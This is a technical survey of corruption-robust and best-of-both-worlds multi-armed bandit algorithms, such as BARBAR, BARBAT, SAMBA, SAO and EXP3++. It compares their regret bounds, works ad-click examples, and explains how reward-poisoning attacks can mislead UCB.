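The √(log T) attacks rely on very large changes to a few rewards. With σ = 1/2, which covers rewards between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, the attacker would have to subtract more than 5 from a single reward. This is impossible when rewards must stay in that range, so the attacker has to wait for more displays, as in the worked example, and the total corruption needed rises back to order log T. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) proves that expected contamination of order log T is enough to force linear regret on any learner with logarithmic regret, and that no smaller order is enough against UCB. The difference between log T and √(log T) matters little to a defender, because at a million rounds ln T is about 14 and its square root about 3.7, and both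 are tiny compared with the regret.

Changing a real visitor's reward may be harder than adding a false one, and adding false data is closer to how bots operate. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) analyzes fake-data attacks on UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, including a version with periodic injections of bounded size.

### Failure without false data

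UCB1 and Thompson sampling can also fail when every reward is genuine and the best arm leads by the same margin in every round. Zimmert and Seldin tested this with a stochastically constrained adversary, which moves all the means together. In terms of rewards, the environment alternates between two phases:

| Phase | Mean reward of the best arm | Mean reward of every other arm |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 − Δ |
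| Poor | Δ | 0 |

Each phase lasts 1.6 times as long as the one before, on a schedule fixed in advance. Zimmert and Seldin varied the number of arms and the gap Δ, and ran each setting 100 times for ten million rounds. The regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling grew almost linearly, although Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of all the algorithms in the companion experiment with fixed means. The moving means hardly affected the other algorithms, which were all designed with adversarial rewards in mind.

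A learner can choose the wrong arm even when the other arm is better in every round, because it compares averages collected at different times. Suppose ad A is always better than ad B by 0.1, and a site has shown each ad 50,000 times. A poor phase has just ended, and both ads have an average of 0.4. The confidence radii are only about 0.02, so we can ignore them. A good phase of 60,000 visitors then begins, and the site happens to show B first.

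1. B earns 0.9 per display, well above its record, so its average climbs and the site keeps showing it. By the end of the phase B's average is 74,000/110,000, or 0.67. A would have earned 1 per display, but its record still says 0.4.
2. A poor phase of 96,000 visitors follows. B now earns nothing, yet its average takes 75,000 displays to sink back to 0.4. Only then does A get another turn. It earns just 0.1 per display, so its average falls too and the site keeps going back to B, which gets about 15,000 of the last 21,000 visitors.

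So about 150,000 of those 156,000 visitors see the worse ad, which causes a regret of about 15,000. If the site had happened to show A first, it would have stuck with A. The same mistake can recur on a larger scale in the longer phases that follow, so regret can keep growing in proportion to T.

Exp3 avoids this problem because it sums importance-weighted loss estimates for every arm over the same rounds. A shift that affects all arms equally adds the same amount to each arm's expected total, so the expected differences between the totals don't change.

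Moving means also arise when two learners play each other. In a dueling bandit, the system picks two options and observes only which one wins, as when a reader chooses between two search results. One approach gives each side of the duel its own bandit algorithm. In the model that Zimmert and Seldin use, option i beats option j with probability (1 + u_i − u_j)/2, where u_i is the fixed quality of option i. The gaps between one side's winning chances never change, but the chances all rise and fall together with the opponent's choice. Zimmert and Seldin conclude that UCB and Thompson sampling are unsuitable here.

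Bandit algorithms have the same weakness in ordinary experiments. Qin and Russo (2022) warn in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* that these algorithms can become brittle when outside factors shift the arms' performance during a trial. Their modified Thompson sampling estimates each arm's performance while controlling for the context of each observation, which can be as simple as when it was made.

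## Elimination algorithms for an unknown corruption budget

About 310 units of corruption can cost a site 200,000 clicks because active arm elimination allows for bad luck but not for false data. A learner that knows an upper limit C on the corruption can allow for both. C units of corruption shift an average of n observations by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues add that amount to the radius of every confidence interval:

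r = √(ln(2KT/δ) / n) + C/n

Here δ is the failure probability that the operator accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true mean however the adversary spends its budget, so the best arm survives. A bad arm i survives only until both parts of the radius are small compared with Δ_i. The first part needs n of order ln(KT/δ)/Δ_i², and the second needs n of order C/Δ_i. Each play costs Δ_i on average, so the arm adds regret of order

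ln(KT/δ)/Δ_i + C

Lykouris and colleagues first prove a looser version with C/Δ_i as the second term, then remark that this term can be replaced by C. Summed over all K arms, the C terms add up to at most KC.

Adding C/n to the radius √(2 ln T / n) increases regret on clean data. In the earlier example with a million visitors and two ads with click probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, setting C = 310 stops the attack. But if nobody attacks, the algorithm now needs about 7,700 displays of each ad instead of 2,760 to eliminate the worse one, and the regret rises from about 550 to about 1,540. With C = 10,000, it needs 118,000 displays of each and the regret is about 23,600.

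### A fast copy and a slow copy

To avoid paying for attacks that never come, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of active arm elimination side by side. Each copy keeps its own averages and its own list of surviving arms. The learner still needs to know C, and each round goes like this:

1. With probability 1/C the slow copy picks the arm. Otherwise the fast copy does.
2. That copy plays the surviving arm that it has played least often and updates its own average for the arm.
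3. The copy drops any arm whose interval now lies below another's. If the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy has to drop it too.
4. If the fast copy has no arms left when its turn comes, the learner plays an arm that survives in the slow copy.

A weak adversary chooses its changes before it knows which copy will play. Each unit of corruption therefore reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C, so the slow copy receives at most 1 unit on average. Lykouris and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units while it is still exploring, even if the adversary adapts to the history. The slow copy's intervals therefore need an extra width of order ln(KT/δ)/n instead of C/n, while the fast copy uses ordinary intervals.

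On clean data both copies are reliable, and the total regret is about twice that of one copy. Under attack the fast copy may drop the best arm and play a bad arm i in nearly every round until the slow copy steps in. The slow copy needs about ln(KT/δ)/Δ_i² plays of arm i to drop it. It plays once in C rounds on average, and at least one in K of its plays goes to arm i. The correction can therefore take about

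K · C · ln(KT/δ)/Δ_i²

rounds. Each of them costs Δ_i, which leaves a regret of order KC ln(KT/δ)/Δ_i. A bound that holds with high probability costs one more logarithm, because the slow copy sometimes has to wait much longer than C rounds for its turn.

C now multiplies 1/Δ_i, which in practice can mean that a mistake takes a long time to correct. With 100 million visitors, an attack of about 413 units makes plain elimination lose 20 million clicks on the two ads. The slow copy needs about 3,700 displays of each ad (ignoring its slightly wider intervals) and gets one visitor in 413, so it corrects the mistake after about 3 million visitors, losing roughly 600,000 clicks. With only a million visitors and C = 310, it would need 1.7 million visitors to finish, so the visitors would run out before it corrected the mistake.

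### A race between many layers

A learner that doesn't know C can prepare for every possible value to within a factor of two. Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of the elimination algorithm, called layers. They choose layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and give the small leftover probability to layer 1. For a million visitors, there are about 20 layers. Here are four of them under an attack of 310 units.

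| Layer | Share of rounds | Rounds out of a million | Average corruption met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500,000 | 155 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31,250 | 9.7 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 1,953 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 1/32,768 | 31 | 0.01 |

Every layer uses the slow copy's slightly widened intervals, which are safe for any layer with 2^ℓ at least C. Layer 9 is the fastest safe layer here, but the learner doesn't need to know that, because when a layer drops an arm, all the faster layers drop it as well. A fast layer that wrongly favors a bad arm can therefore keep playing it only until a safe layer drops it. If a layer has no arms left, the learner plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one.

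The factor C/Δ_i arises as it did with two copies. The fastest safe layer drops arm i after about 1/Δ_i² of its own plays, up to logarithms. It gets roughly one round in C, so arm i can stay in use for about C/Δ_i² rounds, and at Δ_i per round that costs C/Δ_i. Layers also take turns among up to K arms, which adds a factor of K. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

Σ_i [KC ln(KT/δ) + ln T] · ln(KT/δ) / Δ_i

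For pseudo-regret, the term with C has one fewer logarithmic factor. Without corruption, the bound is of order Σ log²T/Δ_i, which is a factor of log T larger than UCB's because each of the log T layers has to identify the bad arms separately.

The argument that replaced C/Δ_i with C for widened intervals doesn't improve this bound. Here C enters through the time a safe layer takes to finish, and the corruption in such a layer is already tiny. In the example, layer 9 would need about 5,500 visitors to separate the two ads but gets fewer than 2,000.

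### BARBAR never drops an arm for good

Gupta and colleagues replaced the layers with a single algorithm that forgives past results. They called it BARBAR, for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It works in epochs of growing length and keeps an estimated gap for every arm, which starts at 1. Let g_i be the estimate for arm i at the start of epoch m. The epoch then runs as follows:

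1. Set n_i = λ/g_i² for every arm, where λ = 1024 ln(8K log₂T / δ). The epoch lasts N_m = Σ n_i rounds.
2. In every round, play arm i with probability n_i/N_m.
3. Divide the total reward from arm i in this epoch by n_i to get an average r_i.
4. Compute a cautious estimate of the best mean, r* = max_j (r_j − g_j/16).
5. Set the new estimated gap of arm i to r* − r_i, or to 2^(−m) if that is larger.

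An arm that appears to be very poor still gets about λ plays in every epoch, so it can recover if its bad results were corrupted. The averages use data from one epoch only. The floor of 2^(−m) on the estimated gaps keeps the algorithm from relying on a tiny gap too early. At least one arm is always at this floor, so epoch m + 1 lasts at least λ4^m rounds.

C now enters the bound additively because the algorithm chooses arms at random. Suppose the adversary spends C_m in epoch m. Arm i is played in a random fraction n_i/N_m of the rounds, so it receives about that fraction of the corruption. Averaged over its n_i plays, this shifts the arm's mean reward by about C_m/N_m (the proof bounds the shift by twice that), however often the arm is played.

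If the shift is small compared with Δ_i, the new estimate is either at the floor or close enough to the true gap. The arm then gets at most order λ/Δ_i² plays in the epoch, which add regret of at most order λ/Δ_i. Since λ grows with log T and there are at most log₂T epochs, the total is at most order log²T/Δ_i, ignoring log log factors and the choice of δ.

If the shift is large, Δ_i itself can be no more than a constant times C_m/N_m. The next epoch plays the arm at most λ4^m times, which is at most 4N_m. So the regret from arm i is at most

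(constant · C_m/N_m) · 4N_m = constant · C_m

and the gap has dropped out. All K arms may suffer this at once, so the damage from epoch m is of order KC_m, and the total over all epochs is of order KC.

Some influence from older epochs remains, because past estimates determine how precisely BARBAR measures each arm. In the proof this influence shrinks by a factor of 8 per epoch while the possible number of plays grows by a factor of 4. The damage at least halves each time, so the sum stays finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, the clean pseudo-regret is of order

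KC + Σ_i log T · log(K log T / δ) / Δ_i

BARBAR improves greatly on the layered race when gaps are small. Gupta and colleagues consider gaps of √(K/T), for which regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable even without corruption. With ten ads and a million visitors, the gap is about 0.003 and the regret about 3,162. BARBAR's bound stays at this order, up to logarithms, as long as C is at most √(T/K), which is 316 in this example. The layered race's bound grows in proportion to C even when C is only a few units.

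Gupta and colleagues show with an example that the factor K is a real weakness of BARBAR. Arm 1 always pays 1 and the others always pay 0. The adversary waits for a late epoch m and sets arm 1's reward to 0 in every round of it, which takes a total corruption of C = N_m, or about λ4^(m−1). All arms now look identical, so all estimated gaps fall to the minimum BARBAR allows. BARBAR then has to relearn the gaps, and in the next epoch it plays every arm λ4^m times, or about 4C. The K − 1 bad arms cause a regret of about 4(K − 1)C, which is 36C for ten arms.

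BARBAR also has very large constants. With ten ads, a million visitors and δ = 1/T, λ is about 21,700, so the first epoch alone shows ads uniformly at random to 217,000 visitors. If the best ad beats each of the others by 0.1, all estimated gaps then equal the floor of 1/2, and the second epoch, which would end after visitor 1,080,000, also shows ads uniformly at random. BARBAR therefore does no better than random display for all million visitors, and its regret is 90,000.

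### Removing the factor K

Gupta and colleagues already avoided the factor K when the learner has extra knowledge. If all the corruption comes before some unknown round, restarting active arm elimination at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is enough. Every block that starts after the attack is clean, and the earlier blocks together last at most about twice as long as the attack. If the learner knows the smallest gap, it can play every arm except the previous epoch's winner a fixed number of times. If it knows the best arm's mean, it can prevent any estimated gap from falling by more than half from one epoch to the next.

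Xu and Li (2021), in *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits*, got the halving rule to work without that knowledge. Their algorithm, CBARBAR, lowers the floor more slowly than BARBAR and gives the apparent best arm extra plays in each epoch. The halving rule removes K because it limits how far corruption can inflate the plays of each arm. If n_i is the number of plays planned for arm i in epoch m, the next epoch plans at most 4n_i. When corruption hides the gap of arm i, that gap is at most a constant times C_m/N_m, so the arm's regret in the next epoch is at most

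constant · C_m · n_i/N_m

The shares n_i/N_m add up to at most 1, so all arms together contribute order C_m to the regret instead of KC_m. The expected clean pseudo-regret is of order C + Σ log(KT) log T/Δ_i. CBARBAR also handles problems where the learner picks a set of arms in each round, such as choosing several ads for a page.

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, reach nearly the same bound by another route and say that they have resolved the open problem about the factor K. For an ordinary bandit with one learner, Xu and Li had done so four years earlier. The algorithm of Hu and Chen, BARBAT ("Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust"), is still interesting for its design, which fixes the length of every epoch in advance at

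N_m = K · λ_m · 4^(m−1)

where λ_m grows slowly with m. Every arm except the apparent best one gets λ_m/g_i² plays, as in BARBAR, and the apparent best arm gets all the rest. Each epoch is between 4 and 14/3 times as long as the one before it, whatever the adversary does. Wiping out an epoch of length C therefore costs at most about 4.7C in the next one, even if the learner plays a bad arm throughout, compared with 36C for BARBAR in the ten-arm example.

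Trusting one arm with most of an epoch is risky early on, when the apparent best arm may be wrong on perfectly clean data. With Δ for the smallest positive gap, this can happen only in about the first log₂(8/Δ) epochs, and it adds K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ to the bound. This term doesn't grow with T, because BARBAT accepts a larger failure probability in short epochs, where a failure costs less. The same choice frees the algorithm from having to know T. The full bound on expected clean regret is of order

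C + Σ_i log T · log(KT)/Δ_i + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ

BARBAT's constants are still a problem. With ten ads and gaps of 0.1, its first four epochs last about 39,000, 173,000, 757,000 and 3.3 million rounds, and it shows the ads almost evenly in all of them.

Fixed epochs are most useful when a learner can't update after every round. In a batched bandit, the learner receives its rewards only at the end of each batch, like a website that updates its algorithm each night. With about log₂T batches (20 for a million visitors), the batched version of BARBAT is identical to the original. With fewer batches, it needs longer epochs and its bound gets worse quickly. For seven batches and a million visitors, the corruption term grows by a factor of about 4 and the main term for clean data by a factor of about 250. Hu and Chen also prove a lower bound for batches with fixed end points, which is close to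 their upper bound when there are at least log T batches and well below it when there are few.

BARBAT extends to V learners who face the same arms and share their results, such as regional servers for one website. They all use the same probabilities and send each other their totals at the end of each epoch, which takes only order V log(VT) messages. Each learner's regret is 1/V of a single learner's, up to logarithmic factors, where C counts the corruption of all the learners' rewards. Hu and Chen report that an earlier method for this setting had a bound of VC + K log²T/Δ per learner.

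Hu and Chen argue that FTRL methods, the main alternative to BARBAT, are hard to adapt to batched and multi-agent settings and are slow because they solve an optimization problem in every round. The NeurIPS version of the work, *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, also reports experiments that support BARBAT's efficiency.

### SAMBA gives up a factor of 1/Δ to save a logarithm

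All the algorithms from the layered race to BARBAT have regret of order log²T on clean data. For BARBAR and its successors, this is because they reliably estimate every arm in every epoch, which takes order log T plays each time. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, avoid this with SAMBA, which Walton and Denisov introduced in 2023 for clean data. SAMBA stores only the probability p_i of playing each arm, starting from 1/K, and adjusts these probabilities after every round, without using epochs, intervals or averages. The arm with the highest probability is the leader, and α is a step size.

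- If the learner plays the leader and gets reward R, the probability of every other arm falls by α · p_i² · R / p_leader.
- If it plays another arm i and gets reward R, the probability of that arm rises by α · p_i · R.
- The leader's probability changes so that the total stays 1.

On average p_i changes by α · p_i² · (μ_i − μ_leader) per round. Once the best arm leads, the probability of a bad arm therefore shrinks like 1/(αΔt), and adding this up over t = 1 to T gives a logarithm. Corruption of size c in one round can push p_i up by at most about 2αc · p_i², while the normal downward drift is at least αΔ · p_i². The learner thus recovers in about c/Δ rounds (Liu and colleagues prove 4c/Δ), and the whole budget causes at most order C/Δ rounds of recovery. The bound on expected clean regret is of order

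K log T/Δ + C/Δ

Liu and colleagues call SAMBA's bound asymptotically optimal, but this holds only if the gap Δ is treated as a constant. Regret of order C from corruption is unavoidable, so the corruption term in SAMBA's bound is too high by a factor of 1/Δ. The first term, K log T/(αΔ), also depends on the gap through α. The proof requires α to be smaller than Δ/(μ* − Δ), so the operator must know a lower bound on the gap before starting, and the term grows like K log T/Δ² when the gap is small. The proof also assumes a single best arm, which CBARBAR and BARBAT don't need.

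Liu and colleagues tested nine arms with means from 0.1 to 0.9 over 100,000 rounds, with α = 0.05 and up to 5,000 units of corruption. They tried four corruption schedules: all at the start, in every second round from the start, in a block starting at round 25,000, and in random rounds among the first 10,000. SAMBA had the lowest regret in most settings, though its lead shrank as the corruption grew. They also varied the number of arms, with 3,000 units of corruption in the block starting at round 25,000. The table gives the average regret from this second test and the run times from the nine-arm experiment. The mirror-descent algorithm is closely related to the FTRL methods.

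| Algorithm | 6 arms | 8 arms | 10 arms | 15 arms | 20 arms | 30 arms | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMBA | 630 | 884 | 1,055 | 1,723 | 2,947 | 3,534 | 2.3 |
| Fast and slow copies | 1,474 | 2,265 | 3,520 | 7,956 | 10,269 | 12,661 | 1.3 |
| BARBAR | 2,011 | 8,814 | 3,599 | 4,801 | 8,675 | 10,695 | 0.7 |
| CBARBAR | 4,189 | 6,901 | 6,285 | 11,874 | 12,668 | 14,644 | 0.8 |
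| Mirror descent | 2,038 | 2,840 | 3,323 | 4,576 | 8,460 | 10,189 | 1,733 |

CBARBAR did worse than BARBAR in five of the six columns, despite its better bound. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either algorithm. The proofs for both rely on drawing an arm at random in every round, but Liu and colleagues fixed the number of plays of each arm before an epoch and played the bad arms together. Without random draws, a block of corruption can fall mostly on one arm, which may explain BARBAR's odd result with eight arms.

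The experiments must also have used smaller constants than the published ones. With ten arms, BARBAR's published λ would have made it play all arms evenly for more than 70,000 of the 100,000 rounds, and its regret would have been far above 3,599.

None of the four schedules reacts to the learner, so an adversary that tailored its attack to SAMBA could presumably do more damage. The block of corruption also comes late, after SAMBA has given the bad arms small probabilities (by round 25,000), and SAMBA changes small probabilities very slowly. Mirror descent took about 17 milliseconds per round, which is slow for a simulation but would be acceptable for many websites.

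### The bounds on one instance

The next table lists the bounds without constants. Here log T stands for any logarithm that involves T or the failure probability, and Δ is the smallest positive gap.

| Algorithm | Needs C? | Bound | Regret concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals | yes | Σ (log T/Δ_i + C) | corrupted, with high probability |
| Fast and slow copies | yes | KC Σ log²T/Δ_i, or Σ log T/Δ_i if nobody attacks | corrupted, with high probability |
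| Layered race | no | (KC + 1) Σ log²T/Δ_i | corrupted, with high probability |
| BARBAR | no | KC + Σ log²T/Δ_i | clean pseudo-regret, with high probability |
| CBARBAR | no | C + Σ log²T/Δ_i | clean pseudo-regret, in expectation |
| BARBAT | no | C + Σ log²T/Δ_i + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ | clean pseudo-regret, in expectation |
| SAMBA | no | K log T/Δ + C/Δ | clean pseudo-regret, in expectation |

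Lykouris and colleagues say that their guarantees also hold for clean regret, and Gupta and colleagues show how to convert BARBAR's bound into a bound on the regret of a single run, measured on clean or corrupted rewards. Clean and corrupted regret differ by at most 2C, so the choice between them matters little for bounds that already contain a multiple of C.

The next example has ten ads, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, and a million visitors. The clean pseudo-regret can't exceed 100,000, so a larger bound on it is useless. The first two algorithms receive the exact value of C.

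| Algorithm | C = 0 | C = 300 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals | 1,243 | 3,943 | 91,243 |
| Fast and slow copies | 1,243 | useless | useless |
| Layered race | 17,178 | useless | useless |
| BARBAR | 17,178 | 20,178 | useless |
| CBARBAR | 17,178 | 17,478 | 27,178 |
| BARBAT | 18,238 | 18,538 | 28,238 |
| SAMBA | 1,382 | 4,382 | useless |

SAMBA's figures in the table are calculated with α treated as a constant. If the best ad has a click probability of 0.6, α must be below 0.2, and the entry for C = 0 rises to at least 6,900. Even with the table's figures, SAMBA's bound is better than CBARBAR's only when C is below about 1,750.

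On this instance, the extra logarithm in CBARBAR and BARBAT adds more regret than moderate corruption does. An adversarial algorithm with regret of order √(KT) has a corrupted regret of 3,162. Adding 2C to get clean regret gives 3,762 at C = 300 and 23,162 at C = 10,000, both lower than the figures for CBARBAR and BARBAT. On clean data, Σ log²T/Δ_i does not fall below √(KT) until there are a little under 100 million visitors.

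## Early algorithms for both worlds: tests, switches and added exploration

The elimination algorithms guarantee nothing useful once the corruption is a constant fraction of T, whereas Exp3's corrupted pseudo-regret stays of order √T however much the adversary changes. An older line of work set out to keep that protection and still do well on clean data. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, looked for one algorithm that satisfies two bounds without being told which kind of rewards it faces:

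- If the rewards are random with fixed means, the pseudo-regret is at most K/Δ times a power of log T, where Δ is the smallest positive gap.
- Whatever the rewards are, the regret is at most √(KT) times a power of log T.

This is the mild form of a best-of-both-worlds guarantee. The strict form allows no extra logarithmic factors and requires order Σ log T/Δ_i in the stochastic case and order √(KT) in the adversarial case. The stochastic bound must use pseudo-regret, because random variation in the rewards alone can make expected regret grow like √T. In the adversarial case, some papers bound the regret itself and others only the pseudo-regret.

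Tossing a coin for each visitor to decide whether UCB or Exp3 picks the ad satisfies neither bound, although UCB alone satisfies the first and Exp3 alone the second. Suppose the two ads have click probabilities 0.7 and 0.5 and there are a million visitors, so each algorithm handles about 500,000. On clean data, Exp3 takes roughly 1/(ηΔ) rounds to shift away from the worse ad, and each display of that ad loses Δ clicks on average. With the usual learning rate η, the total loss is about (ln 2)/η, or 590 clicks. This loss grows like √T, which violates the first bound. Under attack, a short run of false zeros can keep UCB on the worse ad for all of its visitors, which loses 100,000 clicks and violates the second bound.

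An uneven split doesn't help, because Exp3's share would have to be tiny to keep the regret it adds on clean data logarithmic, and UCB would then control nearly all the rounds during an attack. A supervisor that sends visitors to whichever algorithm earns more gets only one algorithm's result per round, so it faces its own two-armed bandit problem, again without knowing whether the rewards are random.

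### SAO tests whether the data still look random

Bubeck and Slivkins called their algorithm SAO, for "Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal". It starts as if the rewards were random and keeps two averages for each arm. The plain average covers the rewards it observed. The weighted average uses importance weighting to estimate what the arm would have earned per round if the learner had always played it. With b = 12 ln T, the version for two arms works like this:

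1. **Exploration.** Play each arm with probability 1/2 until the weighted averages differ by at least 24b/√t. Call the round when this happens τ.
2. **Exploitation.** In each later round t, play the trailing arm with probability τ/(2t) and the leading arm otherwise. After every round, run the tests below.
3. **Adversarial phase.** If any test fails, run Exp3.P for all remaining rounds. This is a version of Exp3 whose regret bound holds with high probability.

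One test checks that the leader's advantage in weighted average stays between 8b/√τ and 40b/√τ, or between one third and five thirds of the advantage that ended exploration. The other checks that each arm's two averages differ by at most 6b/√t for the leader and 6b/√τ for the trailing arm.

Comparing an arm's plain and weighted averages can reveal that its rewards change over time. SAO plays the trailing arm often at first and rarely later, so the plain average mostly reflects early rounds, while the weighted average gives every round equal weight. If the arm improves, its weighted average rises above its plain average.

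While the tests pass, the regret is limited even against an adversary. The learner's average reward from the leading arm is within order b/√t of that arm's true average, which adds at most order b√t to the regret over t rounds. Its average reward from the trailing arm is at most order b/√τ below the leader's, and it plays the trailing arm only about τ log T times. Together, the losses from the two arms give regret of order √T log²T. With random rewards, the tests pass with high probability, and the pseudo-regret is of order log³T/Δ.

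For K arms, SAO deactivates bad arms one at a time and then lowers the probability of each like 1/t. It runs similar tests on every arm, and a single failure triggers the switch. Its bounds are

K log K · log²T/Δ for random rewards, and

√(KT) · log K · log^(3/2) T for adversarial rewards.

The second bound also holds, with slightly different settings, with high probability against an adversary that reacts to the learner's past choices.

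### Watching an arm that one may hardly play

Bubeck recalls in *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2019) that the whole difficulty was to build this defense without hurting performance on random rewards. To reach the optimal rate on random rewards, a learner can play a bad arm only about log T/Δ² times in total, but it must also notice if that arm becomes good at any time.

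If the learner plays an arm with probability proportional to 1/t, its plays of that arm are spread evenly over doublings of time, with about as many between rounds 1,000 and 2,000 as between rounds 500,000 and 1,000,000. To detect an improvement of size Δ with an error probability of about 1/T, the learner needs on the order of log T/Δ² plays. Achieving that error probability within every doubling takes log T times as many plays in total, which explains the squared logarithm in SAO's bound.

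Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, got rid of the extra logarithm by accepting unreliable tests. Their algorithm SAPO ("Stochastic and Adversarial Pseudo-Optimal") is also an elimination algorithm with a switch to Exp3.P. When it evicts an arm, it freezes the arm's average m and an estimate g of its gap, then keeps watching it in phases:

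1. The first phase lasts 1300K/g² rounds, and SAPO plays the arm with probability 1/K in each. Longer phases use lower probabilities, so a full phase of any length gives about 1300/g² plays.
2. If the observed rewards over some stretch of the phase exceed m per play by a total of 130/g, SAPO records a detection. It ends the phase and makes the next one half as long, but never shorter than the first.
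3. If a phase ends without a detection, the next one is twice as long.
4. After about 15 ln(T/δ) detections on one arm, SAPO switches to Exp3.P for good. Here δ is the accepted failure probability.

A phase gives a false alarm on a random arm with probability at most 0.21 and misses a relevant change with probability at most 1/25. Requiring many detections before switching makes a mistaken switch very unlikely. There are on the order of log T phases, each with on the order of 1/g² plays, so the arm's total number of plays is of the optimal order.

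SAPO's lead over an evicted arm keeps late detection from causing large regret. Suppose the arm performs as badly as expected for a phase of L rounds. The learner is then ahead of it by about gL. In the next phase, of up to 2L rounds, the arm's rewards can exceed its frozen average by only about 0.42gL in expectation before a detection ends the phase, and the earlier lead is large enough to offset this.

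SAPO's pseudo-regret is of order Σ log T/Δ_i for random rewards. For adversarial rewards, Auer and Chiang prove a bound of order K√(T log T) and say that a finer analysis replaces the factor K with √K. Their proof lets good runs offset bad ones, so it bounds only pseudo-regret. They also prove that no algorithm with logarithmic pseudo-regret on random rewards can match SAO's stronger type of adversarial guarantee.

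Both algorithms need far more visitors than the site in the example has. With T at a million, 24b is about 3,980, so the two-arm version of SAO would need about 400 million visitors to separate ads with a gap of 0.2. SAPO evicts an ad only when its deficit exceeds 60 confidence radii, which takes about 20 million displays for the same gap. Either algorithm would split all million visitors evenly between the two ads. Bubeck and Slivkins describe SAO as a proof of concept.

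### EXP3++ adds exploration to an adversarial algorithm

Seldin and Slivkins took the opposite route with EXP3++. It runs Exp3 throughout and never switches, but it guarantees each arm i a minimum probability of

min{ 1/(2K), ½√(ln K/(Kt)), ξ_i }

where the designer can choose ξ_i freely. The middle term makes this freedom harmless. Even if every arm always got that much exploration, the total over T rounds would be at most √(KT ln K). The adversarial bound is therefore 4√(KT ln K) for any choice of ξ_i.

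With random rewards, ξ_i determines how often the learner plays bad arms to check them. Seldin and Lugosi set it to 256 ln t/(t·g_i²), where g_i is a cautious estimate of the gap based on confidence intervals. The estimate is 0 while the intervals overlap, so exploration starts at its maximum. Later, the estimate lies between half the gap and the full gap with high probability. The extra exploration of arm i therefore adds up to order log²T/Δ_i² plays, while the probability that Exp3 itself gives a bad arm soon becomes negligible.

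The original EXP3++ estimated gaps from importance-weighted losses. Seldin and Lugosi used plain averages instead, which removed a logarithmic factor from the regret bound and an additive term of order Δe^(1/Δ²), which is about 14 billion when the gap Δ is 0.2. Their bound has the same order in T as the bound for a learner that knows the gaps exactly, so better gap estimates alone would not remove the remaining extra logarithmic factor.

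The published constants are again so large that, with two ads and a gap of 0.2, ξ_i falls below the middle term only after about 330 billion rounds. Until then, EXP3++ behaves like Exp3 with uniform exploration.

| Algorithm | Random rewards | Adversarial rewards | Adversarial guarantee | Needs T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAO | K log K · log²T/Δ | √(KT) · log K · log^(3/2) T | regret, with high probability | yes |
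| SAPO | Σ log T/Δ_i | K√(T log T) | pseudo-regret | yes |
| EXP3++, original | Σ log³T/Δ_i, plus a huge constant | √(KT log K) | expected regret, rewards fixed in advance | no |
| EXP3++, revised | Σ log²T/Δ_i + Σ K/Δ_i³ | √(KT log K) | expected regret, rewards fixed in advance | no |

The table omits constants, as well as logarithms in the K/Δ_i³ term. SAO and SAPO need to know T, and restarting them with larger and larger guesses of T adds further logarithms to their regret bounds, as Zimmert and Seldin point out. Zimmert and Seldin's later algorithm, Tsallis-INF, needs no tests, switches or gap estimates. In *Best of both worlds*, a set of course notes from 2021, Chen, Li and colleagues listed testing and switching as "old, usually deprecated".

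### A short burst of corruption

Suppose that two ads have fixed click probabilities and SAO has just finished exploring. A saboteur then sets the better ad's reward to 0 and the worse ad's to 1 in each round. After about ⅔Δτ rounds, the better ad's advantage in weighted average falls to a third of its old value, and a test fails. Since τ is of order log²T/Δ², the total corruption is only of order log²T/Δ.

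Every reward after the burst is genuine, but SAO has already switched to Exp3.P, which keeps showing random ads in a fraction of rounds of order 1/√T and so loses order √T clicks over the rest of the game. Without the burst, the regret would have been a power of log T. SAPO is harder to force into switching because it waits for many detections, but a saboteur who keeps raising the rewards of an evicted ad can still do it with corruption of order K log T/Δ.

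EXP3++ has no switch to trigger, but for an early burst both versions have only their worst-case bound.

The best-of-both-worlds guarantee allows all of this, because it only limits regret to a power of log T when C is 0 and to about √T for every C. An algorithm whose regret jumps to √T at the slightest corruption satisfies both conditions.

The jump is large when there is enough traffic. With ten ads, gaps of 0.1 and ten billion visitors, SAPO's rate is about 2,070 for C = 0 and about 1.5 million for any C above 0, even with √K in place of K. CBARBAR's rate is about 47,700 + C, which is much lower than SAPO's at C = 300 but gives no useful limit when C is in the billions.

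Gupta and colleagues say that best-of-both-worlds algorithms cannot adapt to nearly random rewards and treat them as fully adversarial. This fairly describes what the two bounds guarantee, but it is not true of every such algorithm. Zimmert and Seldin proved that Tsallis-INF, which Gupta and colleagues include in their list, adapts to a corruption budget.

### Combining SAPO with the layered race

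Lykouris and colleagues sketch a way to handle moderate corruption while keeping some protection against heavier corruption. The operator chooses a number a between 0 and 1/2, and the layered race runs only its faster layers, up to layer a · log₂T. This last layer runs SAPO instead of ordinary elimination, and the learner picks it with probability T^(−a). Any arm it eliminates is also eliminated in all the faster layers.

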